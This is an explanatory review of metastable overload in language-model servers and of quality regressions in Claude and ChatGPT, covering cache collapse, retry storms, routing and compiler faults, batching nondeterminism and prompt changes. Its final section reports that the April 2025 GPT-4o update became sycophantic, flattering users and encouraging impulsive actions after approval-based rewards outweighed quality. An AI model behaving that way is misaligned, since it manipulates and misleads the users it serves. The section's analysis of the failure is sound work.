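The paper's main example has a single server with a capacity of 10 requests a second, a normal load of 9.5, a time limit of nine seconds and three retries. In simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after a surge had ended, but reducing the load to 8 let it empty quickly. The service was metastable at loads between about 9 and 10.5. At lower loads it recovered by itself, and at higher loads it was overloaded even without a surge. At a load of 9.5, it was metastable whenever the queue could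 hold more than about 90 requests, the number the server can clear in nine seconds.

The model's predicted queue lengths at first differed noticeably from the simulator's. They matched closely after the researchers changed two inputs, the load from 9.5 to 9.43 and the time limit from 9 seconds to 10.54. But the researchers tested the match on the same case they had used to make the adjustment, and against a simulator rather than a live service. The model is therefore a good guide to where engineers should test, but weaker evidence of how long a real outage would last.

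The method covers services in which one program sends a request to another and waits for the answer. It does not cover programs that call each other in a circle, although Alvaro and colleagues have not seen this in the kind of cloud services they study. It also leaves out decentralised systems in which machines pass information to their neighbours. Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three connected services, and acknowledge that memory use, which caused the failure at Twitter, can be arbitrarily hard to model.

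*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* raises the more basic objection that the mathematical model assumes the next change depends only on the current numbers, when in a real retry storm it also depends on the order of messages in the queue. The researchers therefore base their own predictions on simulated runs that preserve this order. For the gaming platform, 1,000 such runs took about three minutes and clearly showed the risk of oscillation.

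These methods can find only loops made of effects that somebody has included in the model. In one data centre, the air conditioning failed and a server overheated, so a program that managed temperature put it to sleep. The program that distributed work classified the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. An engineer could have predicted this failure only with a model that included the room's temperature.

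## Language-model servers that do not recover from a short surge

Servers that run language models can stay overloaded without the resent requests that a retry storm requires, because of how they keep conversations in memory. The problem affects agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Three teams published experiments on it in November 2026. Their papers are recent preprints, but the teams found the same failure on different hardware and software, and two had done their main experiments before the third team's paper appeared.

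### What the cache saves

In an agent session, the model receives a task and replies with a command, such as one to run a program's tests. Another program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with its next command. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026), Lu, Zhou and colleagues replayed 216 recorded sessions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The sessions contained 7,108 calls to the model, or about 33 each. The median call was 25,600 tokens (word fragments) long, and 98 percent of the tokens had appeared in the previous call.

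A model has to process the entire conversation before it can write the next reply. The prefix cache stores the intermediate results for the earlier part, so the server only has to process the new part. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that processing a conversation of about 21,600 tokens took roughly 0.15 seconds with the stored results and 2 seconds without them.

These results take up scarce memory on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. The server keeps them while an agent's tools are running because the agent usually sends its next request within seconds. When memory fills up, the server deletes the results that have gone unused the longest.

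In Huang and Liu's main set-up, the cache could hold 400,000 tokens, enough for about 18 sessions of average length. New sessions arrived at 0.035 a second, and around 10 were open at any time. By Little's law, sessions therefore lasted about 10 / 0.035 ≈ 290 seconds on average. If something slows the replies until sessions take twice as long, about 20 will be open at the same arrival rate, and their conversations will no longer fit in the cache. The server then starts deleting results that agents are about to need and has to recompute them, which slows the replies further and keeps even more sessions open at once.

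This is the sustaining effect of a metastable failure. Even when the agents behave normally, new users arriving at the normal rate are enough to keep the failure going.

### A surge that passed and one that did not

Lu and colleagues used two H100 GPUs, one to process conversations and one to generate replies. They ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SGLang, a widely used serving program. Sessions normally arrived at 3.3 a minute. At this load, the first GPU used a twelfth of its processing capacity, and the median time to the first token of a reply was about 0.2 seconds.

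The researchers then raised arrivals for ten minutes. After a 33 percent surge, the server recovered within twenty minutes. After a 100 percent surge, its performance kept getting worse even after arrivals returned to normal. The median time to first token reached about 60 seconds, and the cache's hit rate, the share of the conversation that the server found in the cache, fell from 0.95 to 0.27. The server was still in this state when the run ended about an hour later.

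Goodput for sessions that arrived in that hour was 17 an hour, compared with 138 in a run without a surge. This 88 percent fall is partly due to the strict definition of goodput, which counts a session only if it took at most four times as long as it would have on an idle server and its replies came out fast enough. The server still completed 80 percent as many model calls as in the run without a surge, but many were too late for their sessions to count.

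Operators usually monitor processor use, queue length and the memory occupied by active requests. Before the surge, all three showed ample headroom, but only because the cache was working. The server normally had to process about 2,500 uncached tokens a second. After the larger surge, this rose to between 28,000 and 35,000, and the first GPU's limit was about 31,000.

The hit rate also fell non-linearly as the total length of the open conversations grew. At first it fell only from 0.95 to 0.80, but it dropped to around 0.3 when the total reached about twice the size of the cache. The smaller surge had stayed below this point.

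The delays were worse because SGLang is designed to reserve memory on the second GPU before the first has finished processing a conversation. After the larger surge, requests still waiting for the first GPU held two thirds of the second one's memory. That memory was 97 percent full, but the second GPU was generating only half as many replies as normal, and new requests waited 25 seconds for a place.

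To test whether the leftover sessions were keeping the server slow, Lu and colleagues ran a different surge, made up of short sessions arriving at four times the normal rate. When it ended, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the surge. In one run, the researchers terminated those 65, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let the surge sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. By then ordinary sessions had accumulated, and these kept the server slow after the surge sessions had ended. By minute 90, 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions were open as in a run without a surge.

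### One load, two outcomes

Huang and Liu tested how much the outcome depends on a server's history. They ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single AMD GPU with vLLM, another widely used serving program. Each session made 25 calls and grew from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens. They ran the same 90 minutes of arrivals twice, but in one run they added about 16 sessions over five minutes.

In 9 of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end. The hit rate in these nine runs settled at 0.10 to 0.12, and the hits came from a short set of instructions that all sessions shared. The nine runs finished with 109 to 159 open sessions, compared with 5 to 9 in the paired runs without a burst. In one pair neither run degraded. In the other two both did, so a server could also collapse without a burst, because its normal arrivals happened to bunch together.

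An ordinary overload also leaves a backlog, so Huang and Liu repeated the test with the cache turned off. They lowered the load to about 80 percent of what the server could handle without the cache and added the same 16 sessions. The backlog grew to between 17 and 43 sessions and then shrank in all four runs, though two runs ended before it cleared. The server had no second state in which it could get stuck without the cache, although it was slow to catch up.

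Their capacity figures explain why both states can exist at the same load. With a warm cache, meaning one that holds the results its sessions need, the server can complete about 0.05 sessions a second. With a cold cache, it has to process every conversation from the start at each call. A session's 25 calls add up to some 540,000 tokens. At about 0.146 milliseconds a token, that is roughly 78 seconds of work, so the server can complete only 1/78 ≈ 0.013 sessions a second. The actual load lay between the two:

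0.013 (cold capacity) < 0.035 (load) < 0.05 (warm capacity)

Every hour, 126 sessions arrive. A server with a warm cache can complete 180 an hour, but one with a cold cache can complete only 47, so its backlog grows by about 79 sessions an hour. The growing backlog then prevents the cache from becoming useful again.

Huang and Liu checked the lower figure by collapsing the server and then reducing arrivals. The backlog shrank when sessions arrived at 0.006 a second, stayed about level at 0.010 and grew at 0.014 and 0.018. The break-even point is therefore close to the calculated 0.013. However, the cache did not recover in any of these runs, most of which they watched for two hours.

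An operator can measure both capacities beforehand by running the server with and without its cache, to learn whether the normal load lies in the dangerous range. Predicting when a particular server will collapse is much harder. Bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused collapses in the paired runs, while one of 17 did not, because the outcome also depended on what the open sessions were doing. Huang and Liu tried to calculate how long a healthy server would last before a chance cluster of arrivals made it collapse, but their estimate was too short by a factor of ten.

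The effect also appeared on SGLang. SGLang withstood a two-minute doubling of arrivals in all four runs, whereas vLLM collapsed in 4 of 10 runs under the same burst. With a larger burst, all four SGLang runs degraded, while the four paired runs without a burst stayed healthy. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-32B, a larger model, because at the lowest load tested, a burst left one of four runs persistently degraded, and a longer run without a burst eventually degraded too.

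### Collapses without extra users

Restarting a server or loading a new version of its model empties the cache. Huang and Liu simulated this by clearing the cache and interrupting the requests in progress, without adding load. One of five runs collapsed, the one in which most new sessions happened to arrive while the cache was refilling. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a company that restarts hundreds of servers for an update would run this risk hundreds of times. Huang and Liu recommend admitting new sessions gradually after a restart.

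A change in what users ask for can have the same effect. In another test, short interactive sessions arrived for half an hour, and then long autonomous sessions replaced them at the same arrival rate. Both runs collapsed, though a count of arriving sessions would have shown nothing unusual.

Slow tools can also make a server collapse. In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) made every tool call take 30 seconds longer for a limited time, without adding sessions. The server collapsed in one of three runs when the slowdown lasted 15 minutes, and in all three when it lasted 30 minutes. The tool might be a search engine that another company runs, so a temporary fault there could leave the model server degraded long after the search engine had recovered.

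What the model had learned made no difference to these failures, since Lu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and the other two teams mostly used random text. The model mattered because processing a long conversation takes a lot of computation and the stored results are large. In practice, its learned behaviour could still start a collapse, because a new version that wrote longer replies or called more tools would lengthen sessions, much like the switch from short sessions to long ones. None of the teams tried this with a real model update.

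### How long a collapse lasts

Valse and Jannesari tested whether a collapsed server ever recovers by itself. They used SGLang and vLLM, two types of GPU and two small models, and fixed their criteria before the main tests. In each test, a burst of 200 sessions arrived within a minute. In all 30 runs, the server was still getting no cache hits when the run ended, about two hours after the burst. Every matching run without a burst stayed healthy. Their formal definition of a trapped server also required the backlog to grow at a certain rate, and 23 of the 30 runs met it.

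They also counted earlier and exploratory runs in which the server handled requests in order of arrival. None of the 50 collapsed servers recovered during about 100 hours of observation in total. The order of service matters, though. Under a setting that makes SGLang favour requests whose earlier results are still in the cache, 4 of 9 collapsed runs recovered.

The collapse persisted because the server overwrote each session's cached results before the session made its next call. A collapsed server wrote enough new results to replace its entire cache every 26 to 78 seconds. Several minutes passed between a session's calls, long enough to replace the cache several times, and this interval kept growing with the queue.

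Valse and Jannesari derived a mathematical model from these dynamics. It implies that a collapsed server can complete sessions faster than its true cold capacity. In 57 collapsed runs, the server completed sessions at 1.1 to 2 times that capacity, because short sessions, which take little compute, finished while long ones accumulated. If an operator measured this rate and cut arrivals to just below it, the load could still be more than the server can sustain, and the backlog might not clear.

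The researchers tested this by cutting arrivals to about 1.15 times the cold capacity, below the rate at which the collapsed server had been completing sessions. All three runs stayed collapsed. A deeper cut, to 0.85 times the cold capacity, made the backlog shrink, but all three servers were still collapsed an hour and three quarters later. By the model's estimate, one of the backlogs would take about seven hours to clear after the cut. The test rules out the simple assumption that the backlog would drain at the rate the operator had measured, but some other simple assumptions fit the results nearly as well as the model does.

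A later test supported the model more decisively. The model predicted that if nearly all sessions had exactly 20 calls, completions would almost stop for about 40 minutes after a burst, then arrive in a wave, and then settle at a rate below the cold capacity. Valse and Jannesari recorded this prediction in their own code repository before running the test, and all six runs matched it.

### Ways out of a collapse

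When a server is overloaded, suspending some of the open sessions works much better than the usual response of refusing new work. Refusing new work does little for the open sessions, which still compete for a cache that cannot hold them all. To suspend a session, a gateway, which is a program placed in front of the server, holds back the session's next call until there is room. The remaining sessions can then reuse their cached results again, so their calls need little computation and the server gets through the backlog. A suspended session usually needs one full recomputation when it resumes.

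The table gives the results from real hardware. Recovery here means the cache was working again. The queue usually took longer to clear.

| Action after the collapse | Paper | Runs recovered | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Huang and Liu | 0 of 8 | – |
| Limit new sessions only | Huang and Liu | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Suspend sessions when replies are slow | Huang and Liu | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
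| Suspend sessions above a fixed number | Huang and Liu | 7 of 7 | 6 minutes or less |
| Suspend sessions above a token budget | Huang and Liu | 7 of 7 | under 5 minutes |
| Cut arrivals by 30 percent | Valse and Jannesari | 0 of 3 | – |
| Cut arrivals by about half | Valse and Jannesari | 0 of 3 | – |
| Stop all arrivals for 10 minutes | Valse and Jannesari | 0 of 2 | – |
| Stop all arrivals for an hour | Valse and Jannesari | 2 of 2 | 38–43 minutes |
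| Suspend sessions above a fixed number | Valse and Jannesari | 9 of 9 | within 3 minutes |

Stopping all arrivals for an hour turned away more than 350 sessions. Suspension turned none away, although suspended sessions in Valse and Jannesari's tests waited an average of 6.5 to 9.5 minutes. Their servers also stayed healthy after the researchers removed the limit. In Huang and Liu's tests, sessions that arrived during the recovery took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed.

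A fixed limit on the number of sessions is simple, but it works only while sessions stay about the same length. When Huang and Liu switched from short sessions to long ones, limits of 22 and 34 sessions did not prevent a collapse. Limits of 10 and 14 did, but they made some of the earlier short sessions wait for minutes unnecessarily. On the larger Qwen3-32B model, a fixed limit chosen under a lighter load rescued none of three collapsed runs.

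Huang and Liu's token budget adjusts to the length of the conversations. It admits sessions while the token total is below 75 percent of the cache and suspends them when it exceeds 95 percent. This rescued all three runs that the fixed limit had not. When used from the start, the budget also prevented a collapse in all 12 runs in which the researchers applied a burst or cleared the cache. Huang and Liu acknowledge that Peter Denning proposed the idea in 1968 for computers that were thrashing. The operating system would pause some programs until the rest fitted in memory.

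Such a limit cannot help if even a warm server is too slow for the load. On Qwen3-32B, the budget restored the hit rate, but sessions still arrived slightly faster than the server could complete them, so the queue kept growing. The operator would then need to add machines or turn some users away.

Adding cache postpones the collapse. Huang and Liu let vLLM move older results into 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which more than tripled the cache. Four of six runs with a burst still collapsed, but 40 to 60 minutes into the run instead of 20 to 25. A larger cache fits more sessions but does not raise the cold capacity, so a large enough backlog will still overflow the cache.

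Lu and colleagues instead focus on controlling admission before a collapse. Their system, BASIN, reserves cache space for each session, holds new sessions back when the space runs out, and borrows idle memory from the GPUs that generate replies. On four H200 GPUs, a prototype achieved 2.35 to 3.59 times the goodput of a server that only had extra cache, and 1.2 to 1.7 times that of the best competing scheduler. The full version, which predicts how long each session will become, has run only in simulation. BASIN lets admitted sessions finish, so it may be slower to restore a server that has already collapsed. In simulation, the backlog took more than an hour and a half to drain after the researchers switched BASIN on.

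### What retries add

The three teams studied agents that wait for each reply instead of retrying. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, a fourth preprint from November, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested retries separately, using single requests of about 12,000 tokens on one H100 GPU. The failure they found is an ordinary retry storm and does not depend on losing cached conversations.

Requests arrived at 60 percent of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge, when they arrived at 270 percent. Without retries, the server recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. When clients gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times, none of the requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge received an answer in time. Four attempts per request raise the load from 60 percent of capacity to 240 percent.

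Part of the waste comes from requests that the server continues to process after the client has left. Cancelling these requests did not, on its own, restore service in any run. The server answered only 12 to 38 percent of requests after the surge, depending on the model and the run. By then its queue was about two minutes long, the same as the clients' time limit. A typical retry therefore reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up. The server started work on it, cancelled it and received another retry, which joined the back of the queue. Between 79 and 85 percent of the tokens the server processed belonged to requests that it later cancelled.

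Two other methods worked on all three models tested. Limiting retries to 10 percent of first attempts restored service, but about half of the requests from the surge never got an answer. With the other method, the server attached each retry to the original request if it was still working on that request. Every request then got an answer, though a third to half of the answers to requests from the surge came late.

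Cancellation and attachment can also interfere with each other. If the gateway cancels a request as soon as its client leaves, a retry has no request to attach to. When Zhang and Wang combined the two methods this way, the server did not recover. It did recover when the gateway waited ten seconds before cancelling.

In the experiments, vLLM's standard counter of processed tokens also missed between a third and half of the processing during the overload. The counter includes a request only once its reply has begun, and the server cancelled many requests before that point. A program that added machines according to this counter would have seriously underestimated the load.

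The result depends on how long clients wait before giving up. A surge at 150 percent of capacity left a backlog of only 54 seconds, and all three models recovered despite the retries. If clients waited ten minutes, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes to start the same loop.

### Evidence from production services

All the collapses described here took place in laboratories, on one to four GPUs and with fairly small models. Huang and Liu state that they have no evidence from production, and the other teams report no production incidents. Operators could easily mistake such an incident for heavy demand, since processors are busy and replies are slow in both cases, but they could tell the two apart by the server's hit rate.

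There is better evidence that real services depend on the cache. Huang and Liu cite production records in which coding agents had average cache hit rates of 90 percent within a task. They also analysed a public dataset of everyday work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which the median call contained 136,000 tokens. The cache in their main experiment would hold only about three conversations of that length. Large providers have far more memory, but also many more sessions. No team has yet used real hardware to test a group of servers that share traffic.

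In two records of real traffic from Alibaba's model service, scaled down to the traffic of a single installation, Lu and colleagues found that the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16 to 49 percent. In their simulations, an increase of 25 to 50 percent is enough to make a server collapse if it is already running close to its maximum sustainable load, while a server running at half that load collapses only if arrivals quadruple.

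These thresholds are less certain than the hardware results. On the H100 machines, the simulator's goodput was within 9 percent of the measured values on average for each set-up. On the H200s, it was usually close, but for one combination of scheduling methods it predicted 2.6 times the measured goodput. Lu and colleagues also checked a simpler formula for identifying vulnerable installations, but only against the simulator. Among 36 installations, the formula found all 17 that were limited by their cache but wrongly flagged eight others.

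*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a publicly reported fault in LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to several model providers. The gateway counted each customer's requests in progress to enforce a limit. When a provider failed to respond, the gateway sometimes did not subtract the request from the count. After enough errors the count reached the limit, and the gateway rejected every new request from that customer although none were running. The rejections continued after the provider recovered, as they would in a metastable failure, but the cause was an ordinary software error with no feedback loop and no contribution from a learned component. Pandey and Singh propose making the counts expire or ensuring that the gateway always subtracts a request when it ends.

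## Small changes that degraded Claude and ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026

An overloaded model server is easy to notice because its replies slow down, but a server can also give worse answers while its response times, error counts and processor use look normal. Users reported several such regressions in Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026, and the companies later published accounts of the causes. Most of the causes were small changes that had passed the companies' tests. Only the companies have the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

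### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its models on processors from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each fault affected a different mix of models and customers.

| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
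|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Repair began on 4 September and took two weeks to reach every platform |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Compiler error in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August (the report gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

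The routing fault began when 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to shorter requests, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

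The routing error alone had affected fewer than one request in a hundred for more than three weeks. The new load balancing, which would have been harmless if the routing had been correct, increased the misrouted share twentyfold.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's requests usually kept going to the same server. Suppose that everyone sends 20 requests and 16 percent of all requests go to the wrong servers. If the service routed each request independently, 97 percent of users would get at least one bad answer, and the average user would get about three. If routing were perfectly sticky, 16 percent of users would get 20 bad answers and everyone else would get none. The total would be the same, but some users would find the product broken while most saw nothing wrong. Claude's actual routing was between these extremes. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's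 coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

A misconfigured optimisation on Google's TPU processors caused the corrupted output by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's account does not link this fault to the other two, so they seem to have coincided by chance. This fault still made the others harder to diagnose, because the complaints as a whole matched no single cause.

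The compiler error has a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to these probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's servers pick only from the most probable tokens, which together make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability. In December 2024 engineers found that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround.

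Engineers later traced the loss to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could drop out. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary.

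However, the workaround had been hiding a second error. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the top tokens, which should make mistakes only among the least likely ones. Because of a compiler fault, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). The error could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. As in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues described, repairing one error made the whole system worse, because the old patch had been compensating for another that nobody knew about. Engineers switched to an exact method after finding that it was no longer much slower.

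Anthropic had tested its changes on benchmarks, checked some answers by hand and released new versions to small groups first. It says these checks missed the problems mainly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely changed, and because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

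All three were ordinary faults in configuration, routing and compiled code, and none changed what the models had learned. They were harder to detect because engineers have no exact expected answer to compare with a learned model's output. Engineers could have found the misrouting without judging answers, by counting the short requests that arrived at long-context servers.

### How other users' traffic changes an answer

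The compiler error appeared only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could succeed or fail depending on how many other people were using the server. Nearly all language-model services have a milder form of this dependence even when nothing is broken, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

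A GPU has many cores, and the best way to divide the additions among them depends on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for different requests. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum across several cores and combines the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Busy servers run larger batches, so the load on the server affects the numbers used to compute each answer.

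Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, although engineers had often blamed inconsistent answers on the unpredictable order in which cores finish their work. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), on GPU programs that language models write, also distinguishes the effects of timing from those of batching, and notes that operations whose order depends on timing are uncommon when modern models generate text. The server would give the same answers if the same requests arrived in the same batches, but a user cannot see or control what other people send.

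Rounding differences are tiny, but generating text can magnify them. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the server picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with the random choice of tokens switched off. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 started to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

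All 80 answers may have been equally good, so this variation is not necessarily a regression, but it can affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the GPUs, can significantly change a model's answers. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. The variation also makes real faults harder to investigate, because an engineer who gets two different answers to the same prompt cannot conclude that anything has changed.

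Rounding differences can disturb training too. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two round numbers differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the score collapsed partway through training when the researchers didn't correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when they added a correction or made the two programs' numbers identical.

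Engineers can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This method is slower, because the fixed order is often not the fastest one. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new method and 42 seconds with an improved one.

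Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34 percent. In its tests of the small model Qwen3-8B, some prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 ordinary trials, but only one with the fixed order. LMSYS still recommended the method mainly for debugging and for work that others must be able to reproduce. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why few companies use the method to serve customers.

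*CoRun* (2026) measured how much the fixed order slowed the large Qwen3 model. In one step of text generation, it added about 14 milliseconds to one major operation and between 9 and 19 milliseconds to each of four others. The paper proposes padding batches instead, so that the faster standard routines can still give repeatable results.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began to investigate new complaints, this time about Claude Code. This program sends the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, with each request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect the company's API, which other programs use to access the models directly.

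On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored it to high.

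This was a deliberate trade-off, and the tests had correctly predicted its direction, but they could not measure how much users would mind. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that users suspected the company of saving money, while The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects the episode with an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the change of 4 March only because the company lowered a setting in the product and did not change the model. It had announced the change in Claude Code at the time.

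The change of 26 March contained an ordinary software bug. When a user returns to a session after an hour or more, the server has deleted the session's prefix cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this processing by removing the model's older reasoning from the conversation once, when the user returned. The bug made Claude Code remove it again at every later turn and keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, the model repeated itself and chose odd tools.

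The bug also meant that a change intended to save computation increased it instead. A server can reuse cached results only for the part of a conversation that has stayed the same, and Claude Code was now altering earlier parts at every turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got through human and automated review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the company's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

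Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code again. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew that the changes contained a serious bug, and it does not report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms about sound code. Opus 4.7 was also not publicly available when the bug was released.

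On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a drop of 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

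A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score will typically vary by about 1.8 percentage points around 80 percent by chance, and two runs will typically differ by about 2.5 points. A single comparison could therefore miss a real 3-point drop or show one when the model had not become worse.

Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so this was a case of interaction. The learned component also mattered most in this case, because the harm came from how the models responded to a sentence in the prompt.

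The three changes mostly happened one after another. The lower effort and the caching fault overlapped for twelve days, and Anthropic does not say whether either made the other worse. The brevity instruction came after engineers had undone both. Users still saw what looked like one long, inconsistent decline.

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, the previous autumn. Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and smaller problems explained the complaints, rather than a single large fault. A Codex user, johnzfitch, argues in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the investigation missed a change in a version released on 1 October 2025. The user traced the change and reported it in January 2026.

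### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the ChatGPT regression of April 2025, unlike in any of the Claude cases, training had changed the model itself. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

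OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company prepares such updates. Engineers develop many small adjustments to training, test them separately and then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The finished model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

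This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably strengthened the effect. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

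Changes that are harmless separately can together teach a model to flatter its users. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Approval initially makes up 10 percent of the total reward and quality the rest, and two separate changes each add 15 percentage points to approval's share. With either change alone, approval counts for 25 percent and the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. With both, approval counts for 40 percent and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74. Training then rewards flattery repeatedly, so this small difference in score can make the model flatter users consistently.

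OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It does not estimate how much each change contributed or describe any test in which engineers retrained the model without one of them. An interaction between the changes is therefore plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it. The new reward might have caused most of the harm even without the other changes.

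The update did well in offline tests, which score a model's answers before release, but none of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in a live trial, which measured ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. A model trained partly on user ratings would probably do well on these measures whether or not its answers were good for people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

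Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises New York Times reporting that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to the same reporting, the version had won the live trial because its users came back more often. If the Times is right, OpenAI could have forecast the problem, since its own staff had identified it.

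By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

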